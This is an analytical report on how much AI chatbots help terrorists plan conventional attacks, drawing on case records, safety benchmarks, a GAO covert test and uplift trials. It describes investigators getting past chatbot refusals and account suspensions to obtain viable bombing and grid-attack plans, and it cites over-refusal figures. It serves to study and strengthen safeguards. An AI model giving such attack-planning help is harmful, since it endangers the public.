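Juelich's interviews weaken the earlier view, found in Wells's *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025), that terrorists have been relatively slow to adopt AI. Before Juelich's study, researchers relied mostly on jihadists' posts in online forums and messaging groups, where propaganda is much easier to find than private uses of AI, such as asking about a captured gun. Interviews can reveal private uses that never appeared in those posts.

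Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that AI mostly makes such groups better at what they already do and is less likely to produce new kinds of attack. Even that could lead to many deaths. Premium Times reports that the insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people over 17 years, or about 2,000 a year. If AI increased that rate by 5%, about 100 more people would die each year, over eight times the total in ICCT's count. An increase that small would be very hard to detect because the number of deaths changes from year to year for many other reasons.

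### The missing comparison

To measure uplift, researchers would have to compare an attacker's chance of success with AI to the same person's chance without it. Case records can provide evidence only about the chance with AI, because nobody can observe, for example, the Palm Springs bomber preparing the same attack without a chatbot.

Comparing attackers who used AI with attackers who didn't would not reliably show how much AI helps, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all beginners use a chatbot, which raises their success rate from 5% to 10%, while experienced attackers never use one and succeed 30% of the time. The chatbot doubles the beginners' chances, but the comparison would make it appear to reduce attackers' success. If the most capable attackers were instead the most likely to use chatbots, the comparison would overstate the benefit.

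Comparing the same group before and after it adopted AI is also unreliable. Former Boko Haram commanders said foreign Islamic State fighters introduced them to chatbots. According to Premium Times, these trainers also brought laptops, encrypted software and tools for hiding internet activity. They may well have passed on their own combat experience too. If raids improved afterwards, either the chatbots or the trainers could be the reason.

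The case for uplift would be fairly strong if a detailed log showed that a bomber's device had failed, that he couldn't find the fault in manuals, and that the next test worked after he followed a chatbot's advice. No public record of a completed attack appears to contain such a sequence.

When AI does the work itself, it is sometimes easier to identify what people would have done without it. Juelich writes that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. The tool may only have saved time if they had an engineer available, but it may have given them a capability they lacked if they didn't.

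*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (May 2026) finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operational capability. This describes the case evidence fairly, but it is a weaker argument that the effect is small, because these cases could hardly reveal a moderate effect if there were one.

### Whose chats investigators find

Researchers can count only the AI use that becomes public. The known cases therefore over-represent people who use a commercial chatbot, keep the conversations and then die or get arrested with their devices. A careful plotter who runs an open-weight model on a private computer and deletes the record may never appear in the data. If careful people are also more capable, researchers learn least from these cases about the attackers who could do the most with good advice.

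Completed attacks are also easier to study than foiled plots. Investigators search the attacker's devices and come under pressure to explain what happened, while prosecutors in a foiled plot may keep the evidence secret until trial. This could explain why half of the plots ICCT examined ended in attacks, compared with the roughly 11% success rate that Benda and Doctor found for American bomb plots.

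Suppose that 10 of 100 plots succeed, and that plotters use a chatbot in half of the successful plots and half of the failed ones, without affecting the outcome. Five successful plots and 45 failed ones then involve a chatbot. If the public learns about chatbot use in four of the successes and four of the failures, the known AI cases will have a success rate of 50%, five times the true rate of 10%. The chatbot would look powerful only because investigators disclosed its use in a larger share of the successful plots.

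The raw number of cases involving each chatbot also can't show which company has the weakest safeguards. Fishman told the Southport Inquiry that he was not surprised to see ChatGPT so often in a list of cases, because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. If all chatbots were equally useful to attackers, one with ten times as many users would appear in about ten times as many plots.

Growth in ordinary chatbot use could also explain part of the increase over time. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a notable rise in 2025 in cases where extremists used AI to plan, research and prepare attacks. Some of them presumably asked a chatbot questions they would have typed into a search engine a few years earlier. Researchers and journalists now look for chatbot use and report it, while few people would count a plotter's use of a search engine.

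The public lists may miss many cases. Head Topics reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement over credible and imminent attack planning in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the people referred probably never intended to attack anyone, and several referrals could concern the same plot. But the figure covers only one company over three months, while Tech Against Terrorism's list has about 30 cases in total.

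## What tests of chatbots have shown

Testers can see every question and answer in a chatbot conversation, which investigators of real attacks seldom can. Tests from 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt that popular chatbots sometimes help people who ask about bombings or attacks on a power grid. It is much less clear whether that help would make an attack more likely to succeed. No published test appears to compare people planning a conventional attack with and without a chatbot.

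### Answering, accuracy and uplift

Tests can most easily measure whether a chatbot answers a dangerous question or refuses. Judging whether the answer is correct takes an expert, and finding out whether it helps people perform better takes an experiment with human participants.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers ask two models the same 100 questions about explosives. Model A answers 40 and gets 10 right, while Model B answers 15 and gets 12 right. Model A does worse on refusals, but Model B gives more correct answers. If a quick web search would turn up all 12 of those answers, though, Model B may not improve a beginner's chances at all.

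### Benchmarks that include explosives

A benchmark is a standard set of questions that testers put to many models. At least two well-known benchmarks group explosives with CBRN weapons, although most frontier frameworks don't. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. One of its twelve hazard categories, "indiscriminate weapons", covers both CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives.

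A model can get a good grade in that category and still handle questions about explosives poorly. Suppose a fifth of the questions concern explosives, and the model gives an unacceptable answer to 5% of those and to none of the others. Its failure rate for the whole category is 1%, a fifth of its failure rate on explosives.

FORTRESS, which the data company Scale AI published in 2025, has 500 prompts in three areas. One area is CBRNE, and another is political violence and terrorism. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the model's answer, so the score reflects how much harmful material a model gives as well as whether it refuses. Scale AI also wrote a harmless version of each prompt to catch models that refuse too much.

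The models it tested are now old, but the results show the trade-off developers face between limiting risk and answering harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of about 14 out of 100 but refused about 22% of the harmless prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 1.4% of them, but its risk score was about 66. These scores combine all three areas, so they don't show how either model did on explosives.

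Tech Against Terrorism, the group behind the list of 30 cases, published a more specialised test in July 2026. Its CT-AI Benchmark used almost 2,400 single prompts to test 27 models and scored how usable their help was. Single prompts make it practical to compare many models, but a real user can ask again after a refusal.

A low failure rate can make a chatbot seem safer than it is. If a chatbot gave usable help in response to 1% of prompts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one usable answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because the company may notice the pattern and close the account. A benchmark of single prompts can't test that protection.

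The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN on a test published in March 2026. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence and questioned ten chatbots. Eight usually helped. The other two, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, refused more often than not.

The supposed boys made their violent intentions fairly obvious, so this is a good test of whether a chatbot responds properly to warning signs. It is a weaker test of technical help. Telling a would-be attacker where a building is counts as assistance, and a chatbot should refuse to do it, but the attacker could find the same location on an ordinary map.

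### Four chatbots and two scenarios

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in a way closer to how a determined plotter might use them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, found that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours.

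According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO used surveys and web traffic data to choose four AI platforms. It randomly assigned two to help plan a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. All four resisted at some point, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators bypassed these safeguards. GAO hasn't published its prompts or revealed which platform produced which plan.

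| | Bombing | Attack on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Method suggested | A vehicle bomb, by both platforms | A drone by one platform, firearms by the other |
| Experts' view | The device would detonate | The attack would have an effect |
| Reported mistakes | Apparently a date that matched no scheduled event | Inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers |

The investigators assigned scenarios at random, so they couldn't give each chatbot the one in which they expected it to do worst. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran only one test on each of the four chatbots, so the results can't be used to rank them. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results described only one point in time.

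Four tests are still enough to make a fluke unlikely. If each test had a 10% chance of producing usable information, all four would do so about once in 10,000 times, or once in 16 if the chance were 50%. Getting past the safeguards was probably not unusual for investigators with this much skill and patience.

GAO did not test the same platforms on a chemical or biological attack, so its results can't show whether safeguards are weaker for bombs than for nerve agents. One might expect them to be weaker if a formal threshold leads to stronger safeguards.

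### What the experts checked

GAO also checked the chatbots' plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, says investigators showed the instructions to the commander, who confirmed that the device would detonate.

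IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO modified some of its checks for safety and did not test every instruction. GAO called the plans "largely viable", but stressed that it was judging whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed.

On their site visits, the investigators also found mistakes in the plans. One map had roads in the wrong places, and high walls would have blocked the view of some targets. But Walsh told Cybernews that the two bombing platforms were "free of hallucinations". That seems unlikely to be true of everything they produced, because one platform proposed a date on which no matching event was scheduled, and only the bombing platforms seem to have given exact dates. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions, where an error would matter most to someone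 building a device.

An expert's approval of the instructions is good evidence that they were accurate, but it doesn't show that a beginner could follow them. The investigators couldn't safely ask an untrained person to build the bomb, so we don't know from these tests how much practical skill, Kenney's *mētis*, a beginner would still have needed.

The expert review is relevant to OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable, because GAO found a specialist who could judge a chatbot's advice on explosives. A developer could have a specialist do this before release, with better access to its own model and more than one attempt.

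### Where the plans came from

According to MeriTalk, the investigators put the plans together from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from the rest. GAO referred OpenAI to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three, or less than 1%, fell short of its policies. Walsh also described a discussion with one company, probably OpenAI, about more than 300 prompts. The company's representatives said that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer alternatives.

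"That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, meaning that the investigators got what they wanted anyway. A chatbot can respond properly more than 99% of the time and still fail if the remaining responses contain the information an attacker lacks.

But OpenAI's objection could also be right. The three bad answers may have contributed little if the investigators already knew most of what they needed or found it elsewhere. Outsiders would need a record of where each part of the plan came from to settle this. GAO has good reasons not to publish one, since it would amount to annotated instructions, but independent experts could examine it in private.

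OpenAI later tried the same requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said that Astra refused the prompts that had led to the three bad answers and generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO did not independently verify this. Replaying old prompts is also a weaker test than using a new tester, who can change the next question after a refusal. The result suggests that OpenAI fixed some of the failures, but not that GAO's investigators would fail if they tried again.

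### Hours instead of weeks

In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), GAO wrote that the details "were not novel" and that many were available on the internet. GAO was concerned about speed, and wrote that plans that could have taken weeks or months had taken hours with AI.

GAO measured how many hours the planning took with a chatbot but did not test whether it would have taken weeks or months without one. Anthropic pointed out that without this baseline, the test could not measure uplift. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would have been useful but said measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. If the same investigators could have produced a similar plan in 24 hours with a search engine, the chatbot saved them half a day.

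Anthropic's objection is a strong argument against the claim that AI makes attacks much easier, but it doesn't affect the finding that the safeguards failed. If a company bans help with explosives and its chatbot gives that help, the company has broken its own rule, even if the user could easily have found the information elsewhere.

Even saving several weeks of research might help a plotter less than it seems to. Someone reading at home attracts less attention than someone buying materials or recruiting an accomplice, so faster research shortens a relatively safe part of the plot. It may matter more for a person who would otherwise lose patience and give up, but GAO's test is weak evidence of that effect because its investigators were professionals with an assignment to finish.

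Some of GAO's other findings could matter more than those on speed. It wrote that the platforms could suggest ideas or methods that basic research would not readily turn up. According to ABC News, it also concluded that at least one platform gave enough information to help a malicious actor avoid detection and produce a very large bomb.

Police stop most American bomb plots, and the largest attacks cause a large share of the deaths, so that kind of help would address the most important obstacles. But GAO had no comparison group to show how much of this a user could have learned without a chatbot.

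The findings also bear on OpenAI's "net new" criterion. GAO's statement about novelty supports leaving out vehicle bombs as an old method, but the criterion also mentions cost. If AI does reduce weeks of skilled work to a few hours, planning costs less, and anyone applying the criterion as written would want to know how much less.

A plotter with a plan still has to get the materials. Walsh told Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the shop for its user. He compared it to a travel agent that can plan a holiday but not yet book it, and he expects that to change with AI agents, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent that placed orders would save a plotter some effort, though suppliers could still refuse or report the orders.

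### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Google noted that GAO had used earlier models. In Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, says it has upgraded "every layer" of its technology and that its models now refuse requests with hidden criminal intent. These claims may well be true, but nobody appears to have independently repeated GAO's tests.

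Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system. It said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. It also said it couldn't verify GAO's findings, and asked for more detail so that it could reproduce them and perhaps strengthen its protections.

GAO also reported what happened after the suspicious conversations, which partly tests those layers. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two companies removed parts of the chat histories after the investigators had already seen the answers, and GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were deliberate.

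A company that notices the conversation a week later could still give the police a name in time for them to act. The state laws don't require companies to do this for an ordinary bomb plot, but Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO study, has called for them to report illegal activity to law enforcement.

GAO tested only commercial services, so its results don't cover someone using a private copy of an open-weight model.

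GAO made no recommendations, because it was reviewing private products rather than government agencies. Hassan takes over as chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in January 2027 and plans an early hearing on AI risks. She said the study showed that the threat was "no longer theoretical". The study does show that a skilled and persistent user can get dangerous help from the main commercial chatbots. She also said that without action by Congress, a major AI-assisted attack is a question of "when" and not "if", but four tests can't establish that prediction.

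### A trial with a control group

A biology study made the comparison that GAO's study lacked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one that could use AI models and one that had the internet but no AI. From June to August 2025, the participants attempted real laboratory tasks that together represented much of the work of producing a virus.

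Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, whereas GAO randomly assigned chatbots to scenarios. The two groups of people should have had similar talent, experience and patience on average, so if one did much better, AI would be the likely reason. The trial also measured marginal risk, because the comparison group had the internet.

Most beginners failed to complete the core virology tasks even with AI. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 in the group without AI (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical.

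The trial was too small to show that the models gave no help. With so few successes, a rough 95% range for the difference in success rates runs from nearly nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better. A six-point gain would almost double the 6.6% success rate of the group without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

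The results for individual tasks were a little more favourable to AI, with the AI group succeeding more often in four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though even that could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success less likely or more than twice as likely.

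Modest help with each step of a job can greatly raise a person's chance of completing the whole job. If a job has five independent steps and AI raises the chance of completing each one from 60% to 70%, the chance of completing all five rises from about 8% to 17%. The trial found no such increase in overall success, perhaps because the people who struggled with one task also struggled with others, or because the trial was too small to detect an increase.

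The result is a reason not to read too much into tests that assess only a chatbot's answers, including GAO's. AI models were already doing well on written biology tests when the trial took place, but the people using them did not complete more of the work.

The trial is also out of date. It used models from mid-2025, while GAO tested those available in spring 2026, and developers have released more capable ones since. There appears to be no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Newer models may explain steps better or recognise a mistake from a photograph more reliably, so the trial doesn't rule out a larger benefit from them.

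The percentages also don't carry over to explosives. Laboratory biology involves long procedures in which a small error can ruin days of work, and few beginners complete them, even with help. If more beginners could build a simple bomb without AI, a chatbot would have less room to improve their chances. But when a weapon has fewer difficult steps, good advice on a single problem might also be enough to turn a failure into a success.

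## What a threshold for conventional attacks could look like

A company that wanted a threshold for bombings or attacks on a power grid would have to decide what to measure, which result would require it to act, and who could delay a release. No major developer appears to have published such a threshold, so the four designs in the table are sketches, but each draws on an existing practice of companies, legislators or testers.

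| Design | What testers measure | What triggers action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add explosives to the CBRN category | How much the model helps a non-expert build and use a high-yield explosive | A clear gain over public tools | The people who already rule on CBRN results |
| Define severity by casualties | How much the model adds to the chance of an attack above a set toll, whatever the method | A material contribution to an attack of that size | Legislators or company leaders set the toll, and release reviewers apply it |
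| Test attack planning as one capability | The quality of whole plans across several methods | A clear gain in any method, or in a stage that all methods share | Release reviewers, with advice from terrorism specialists |
| Keep usage policies but name an owner | Whatever tests the owner chooses, with published results | The owner's judgement | The owner, who can delay the release |

### How the designs compare

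Adding explosives to the CBRN category would take the least new writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's threshold, which a model reaches if its instruction would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" and gives material uplift beyond public research and tools. Adding "or a high-yield explosive" would extend the threshold to truck bombs. But the paper scores Amazon at only 25% for quantifying its thresholds, and the longer version would be just as vague about how much uplift is material.

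One developer of open-weight models already tests explosives alongside CBRN weapons. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), testers assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home. They also examined versions of the model that no longer refused requests, and these produced realistic-looking recipes. The testers considered the model safe to release because they judged that no recipe was complete enough to follow at home or went beyond what is on the web. They left out biological and nuclear weapons as impractical for such an attacker, which reverses the priorities of most frontier frameworks. However, they judged the model's answers themselves and did not compare people working with and without it.

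A threshold based on casualties could also cover attacks that adding explosives to the CBRN category would miss, such as driving a van into a crowd. If it counted economic damage too, it could cover gunfire at an electrical substation.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that safety-critical industries judge severity and likelihood together, while AI companies mostly use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. An AI company could similarly limit the deaths its model adds each year. In the earlier invented example, with 200 attempts a year and five deaths per success, a model that raised the success rate by one percentage point would add ten deaths a year. A trial could estimate the increase in the success rate, but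 the company would need the police or intelligence agencies to estimate the number of attempts.

Legislators could partly cover conventional attacks by adding explosives to the item on expert-level help in California's definition of catastrophic risk, which already requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But with a single cutoff, a bomb that killed or seriously injured 49 people would not count. Several tiers would make the cutoff less abrupt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes medium, high and critical levels, based on how much a model helps a malicious actor achieve a predefined scenario. The same approach would work for bombings of different sizes.

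The third design tests planning itself. The GAO investigation came closest to this, since it covered both a bombing and an attack on the grid. Such a test could detect whether a model would still help a plotter who switches from a chemical weapon to a bomb. It could also cover help with avoiding the police, which matters for almost any method. The drawback is that planning an attack has much in common with planning a festival or a delivery route. A company can't remove that ability from its model without making it much less useful for everyone else, so its safeguards would have to depend on signs that a user intends harm.

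Naming an owner would be the quickest change, because nobody would first have to prove that a truck bomb is "net new". Anthropic already has much of what it needs. A spokesperson told Axios that the company hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its systems "before a model ever goes live". Anthropic would have to add a right to delay the release and a public summary of the results. However, an owner under pressure to launch could find almost any result tolerable. It would help if the company also had to publish its reasons whenever its leaders overruled the owner.

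### A CBRN trial with a threshold built in

The first three designs depend on deciding what counts as a clear gain. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published a detailed method for this in July. Most of them worked at Amazon, and they tried the method on an unnamed frontier model before its release. They set three kinds of criteria:

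- **Participants.** These had to be non-experts with a little relevant education. For chemical weapons, that meant at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but no completed degree in it. Complete beginners couldn't have acted on the model's advice, and experts wouldn't have needed it. The nuclear part had no minimum.
- **Scope.** Each plan had to cover the main stages of an attack, from finding resources to using the weapon, and aim for at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario instead involved acquiring and smuggling material.
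- **Contribution.** The model had to improve the plans by more than public tools did.

Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with about 530 usable participants in three groups. One group used only an ordinary search engine, another used the model from the start, and the third planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. This design let them distinguish *generative* uplift, in which the model helps someone write a plan from scratch, from *revisionist* uplift, in which it improves an existing plan.

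Technical experts and specialists in terrorist operations then scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for example ten percentage points on an estimated chance of success. It also had to appear for both kinds of uplift.

| Type of weapon | Share of the model's instruction rated expert-level | Material uplift |
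|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

After the radiological result, the developers retrained the model and updated its filters. They report that it no longer exceeded the threshold in a second test. The threshold led to a change before wider release, but the company that built the model also helped set the criteria and judge the results.

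The large differences between weapons are a reason to give explosives their own result, even within a CBRNE category. The chemical result also supports testing attack planning separately. The model gave no detectable technical help, so a test of chemistry alone would have missed that it came close to the threshold for improving the operational side of existing plans, such as avoiding the police.

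Large bombings would meet the floor of 100 casualties, which includes injuries as well as deaths and, in the radiological scenario, people exposed to dangerous radiation. The Oklahoma City bomb passed the floor on deaths alone, and the Boston Marathon bombs injured more than 260 people. The average bombing in the RAND-MIPT data killed or injured about 19 people, so most bombings would fall short, but so would most CBRN attacks. According to Gupta and colleagues, only 11 of 387 chemical plots in START's database caused at least 100 casualties, and no biological or radiological plot did. The study therefore leaves out explosives because of the type of weapon rather than the size of the attacks.

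Conventional attacks are also missing from earlier trials. Gupta and colleagues list ten previous studies of uplift with human participants, of which nine mainly concern biology and one covers CBRN weapons together.

### A safe version for bombings

A company could adapt this method by recruiting people with some technical education but no experience of explosives and randomly assigning them to two groups. One group would use the model and a search engine, and the other would use only the search engine, with its AI-written summaries switched off. Both groups would have the same amount of time, imaginary budget and fictional location. Participants would write plans but would not buy, build or test anything.

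Bomb-disposal officers and former counter-terrorism investigators would score the plans without knowing who had used AI. Staff would first remove any phrases that revealed AI use, as in the CBRN study. The company would vet the participants, keep the plans on secure computers and publish only the scores. Separate teams could also write different parts of each plan, so that no participant saw the whole.

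The trial might not need to be very large. With 45 people using the model and 90 using only search, roughly the numbers for each weapon in the CBRN study, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points, assuming individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Testing many measures at once would require more people. Even so, grading plans requires far fewer participants than the pass-or-fail outcome in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, because each graded plan provides more information.

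Expert scores are less reliable as predictions. The more cautious panel in the CBRN study gave the AI-assisted chemical plans an average 11% chance of causing mass casualties, while about 3% of real chemical plots caused 100 or more casualties. Either these plans were unusually good or experts overrate plans on paper. The difference between the two groups' scores is therefore more useful than either score alone, since any overrating should affect both groups.

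Written plans could overstate the model's help, because a good plan doesn't give anyone practical skill. They could also understate it, because a chatbot may be most useful when the user needs to find out what went wrong, and nobody in this trial would get that far. Testers could partly fill that gap by having the same participants repair a faulty but harmless machine, with and without AI.

### Brobst's three proposals

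In his Breaking Defense article, Ryan Brobst proposes changes that AI companies could make without waiting for such a trial. The first is to give conventional threats similar importance to CBRN threats. Companies would hire specialists in terrorism and conventional weapons, and review risks by probability as well as size. Anthropic has already begun some of this hiring. Semafor reported in March that OpenAI had a job similar to Anthropic's explosives post, though the OpenAI vacancy Axios described in July covered biological and chemical risks.

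Second, he wants companies to work with police and intelligence agencies to find accounts that people use for illicit activities, even if their conversations don't immediately break the terms of use.

The third proposal, which he considers the most important, is to strengthen safeguards on conventional weapons systems. He is particularly concerned about chatbots translating technical manuals and designing replacement parts. He argues that people are more likely to use information when it is easier to access, even if it is already public.

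That argument fits poorly with a threshold based on uplift. Ordinary software can already translate a manual, so a comparison with public tools might show little gain. Brobst's third proposal therefore makes more sense as a change to usage policies and filters. The hiring would help with any of the four designs, since each needs people who can judge the results.

Brobst also appeals to the companies' self-interest, warning that a major AI-assisted attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation, including compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models.

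### Costs and objections

A threshold for conventional attacks doesn't require spending as much on them as on biological attacks. Equal priority would be hard to justify if it took people away from work on pandemics. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named biological attacks as his greatest worry about misuse and thinks casualties could reach millions. For conventional attacks, a company could have a specialist question each new model for a few days, and run a full trial only if the model's advice had clearly improved. Bomb-disposal officers have different skills from virologists, so the two efforts would compete mainly for money and managers' time.

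Stricter safeguards would also affect people who ask about explosives and drones for good reasons. Brobst's third proposal could affect miners and demolition firms that need to know about blasting, drone operators who repair their own aircraft, and historians who translate old weapons manuals.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 wrongly refused only 0.09% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, or 0.47% in its consumer app. These figures exclude the effect of the extra filters in Anthropic's products. They are also averages across 16 policy areas, with no separate rate for explosives. If one harmless request in 1,000 came from a blasting engineer and the model refused all of those requests, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. Some evidence suggests that wrongful refusals cluster in certain subjects. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* quotes Anthropic's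 finding that an earlier model's refusals of harmless requests were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

Companies could measure how often their models refuse harmless requests and publish that rate beside the risk. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025), a Scale AI benchmark, reports both, and explosives account for 65 of its 180 CBRNE prompts, more than any other class. A company could ask miners and drone operators to write the harmless prompts, and offer verified professionals looser safeguards, as Anthropic does in some other fields. Checking credentials would still be inconvenient, and it would work better for a mining company than for an amateur historian.

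Surveillance is a stronger objection to Brobst's second proposal than to a threshold. In a trial, volunteers supply the conversations, so nobody has to read customers' chats. His proposal would have companies look for suspects among people who may have broken no rule, which would produce the same mass of false alarms as automated filters. In a narrower version, the police would obtain a court order for the account of someone they already suspected, and the company would publish how many orders it received. This would protect more people's privacy, but it would miss attackers the police had never heard of.

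Another worry is that every model would cross a threshold as low as a competent answer about bombs. In the CBRN study, the model's instruction met the standard for expert quality in all four fields but gave material uplift in only one. The model would have crossed a threshold based on expert-level answers in all four, including the three where it added little to a search engine. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends measuring the risk a model adds to the tools an attacker already has.

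That comparison has to stay fixed, or the total risk could grow unnoticed, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" effect. If every new model turned out to be much better than a search engine, the threshold would no longer distinguish between releases, but it would show that all of them need strong safeguards.

Open-weight models are the hardest problem. Their developers can test them with the refusals removed, as the Apertus testers did, and must do so before release. But one company's threshold doesn't restrict another company's model running on a plotter's own computer. Biological thresholds have the same weakness, and companies still keep them. Most attackers known to have used AI chose commercial chatbots.

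A company could deal with part of this by adding a third group to the trial that uses the best free open-weight model. Comparing the company's model with search would show how much AI as a whole helps a bomber, and comparing it with the open-weight model would show how much of that help the company could still prevent by restricting its own product.
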